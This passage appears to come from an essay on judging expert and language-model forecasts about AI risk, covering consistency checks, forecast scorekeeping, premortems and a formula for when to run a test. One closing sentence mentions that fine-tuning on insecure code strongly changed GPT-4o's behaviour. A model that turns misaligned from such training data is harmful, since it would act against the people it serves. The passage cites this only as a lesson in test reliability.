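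One commenter guessed that asking experts directly for the yearly risk would work better than combining estimates of its parts. Krys, who worked on the models, replied that experts had told the team they found narrower questions easier. That doesn't show their answers to those questions are more accurate. Researchers could compare the two approaches on something with a known answer, such as last year's losses from one type of attack.

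The language models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but this agreement is weak evidence that either group is right. The models learned from text that such experts write, so they may make the same mistakes. Comparing their estimates can still reveal problems with a question. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware risk with language models, they traced a consistent gap between the models and the human panel to ambiguous wording.

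Lorenz and Fritz propose two checks that don't require knowing the true risk. Estimates of similar quantities with known answers should be accurate, and estimates should move in the right direction as evidence is added or removed. An estimator that fails either check doesn't deserve trust, but one that passes may still be wrong, because predicting an AI agent's benchmark score, for example, is very different from predicting how many criminals will use it.

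Checking experts' answers for internal consistency takes even less effort. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, they judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not believe the chance is that high, but also asking them for the combined chance would show whether their answers are consistent.

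Checking answers selectively can bias an estimate. In its staff survey, Anthropic followed up with the five people who gave the more worrying answers. Questioning only those people can lower the overall estimate but is unlikely to raise it. Following up with a random selection of respondents would avoid this bias.

### Keeping score

Researchers can test their own judgment by writing down a forecast before each experiment. A useful entry includes a probability or a range, the exact measure that will be used to score it, and the forecast from a simple rule, such as assuming no change. Someone who forecasts five comparisons a week will have 200 in 40 weeks, enough for a good chance of telling 60% accuracy from coin flips. Because skill varies so much between kinds of prediction, researchers should score predictions about tuning separately from those about new training data or future models.

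A record of this kind leaves out the ideas a researcher rejected. A laboratory could test a small random sample of them, perhaps one in 20. If the rejected ideas do as well as the chosen ones, the researcher's judgment isn't improving the selection.

Before training on unfamiliar data, a team can also use Klein's *premortem*. Everyone imagines that the project has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. This can produce a list of behaviors to test for, though not their probabilities, and it gives people with doubts an easy way to raise them.

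Publishing a simple rule's forecast beside the expert's shows readers how much of the forecast depends on the expert's judgment. If METR's forecasters had seen a forecast of no effect next to their average forecast of 38% less working time, they would at least have had to explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the institutions making AI forecasts be independent of the organizations they forecast. The same reasoning applies to scoring forecasts, since a company has an interest in its own safety forecasts appearing accurate.

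### When to test instead of guessing

Often the best use of an expert's forecast is to decide whether to run a test. Let p be the chance that the expert's guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, C the cost of a test, and e the chance that the test itself gives the wrong answer. Relying on the guess has an expected cost of p × L, and relying on the test costs C + e × L. The test is therefore worth running when:

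C < (p − e) × L

Suppose a team must choose between two training methods, and the wrong choice would waste $50,000. The expert is wrong 10% of the time, and a small trial that costs $2,000 is wrong 3% of the time. Running the trial would reduce the expected loss by 0.07 × $50,000 = $3,500, which is more than the trial costs, so the team should run it. If the trial cost $5,000, the team should rely on the expert.

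p should be based on the expert's record rather than their confidence. If an expert claims a 2% chance of error, the trial looks worthless because it is wrong more often than that. But if the expert's past guesses made with the same confidence were wrong 10% of the time, skipping the trial would cost the team $1,500 on average.

A test that is easy to run can also be too unreliable to help. Training on insecure code had a strong effect on GPT-4o but only a weak one on many open models, so a team that tested a small open model first might have concluded that the data was harmless. If a test is wrong at least as often as the expert, it isn't worth substituting for the expert's guess, however easy it is to run.
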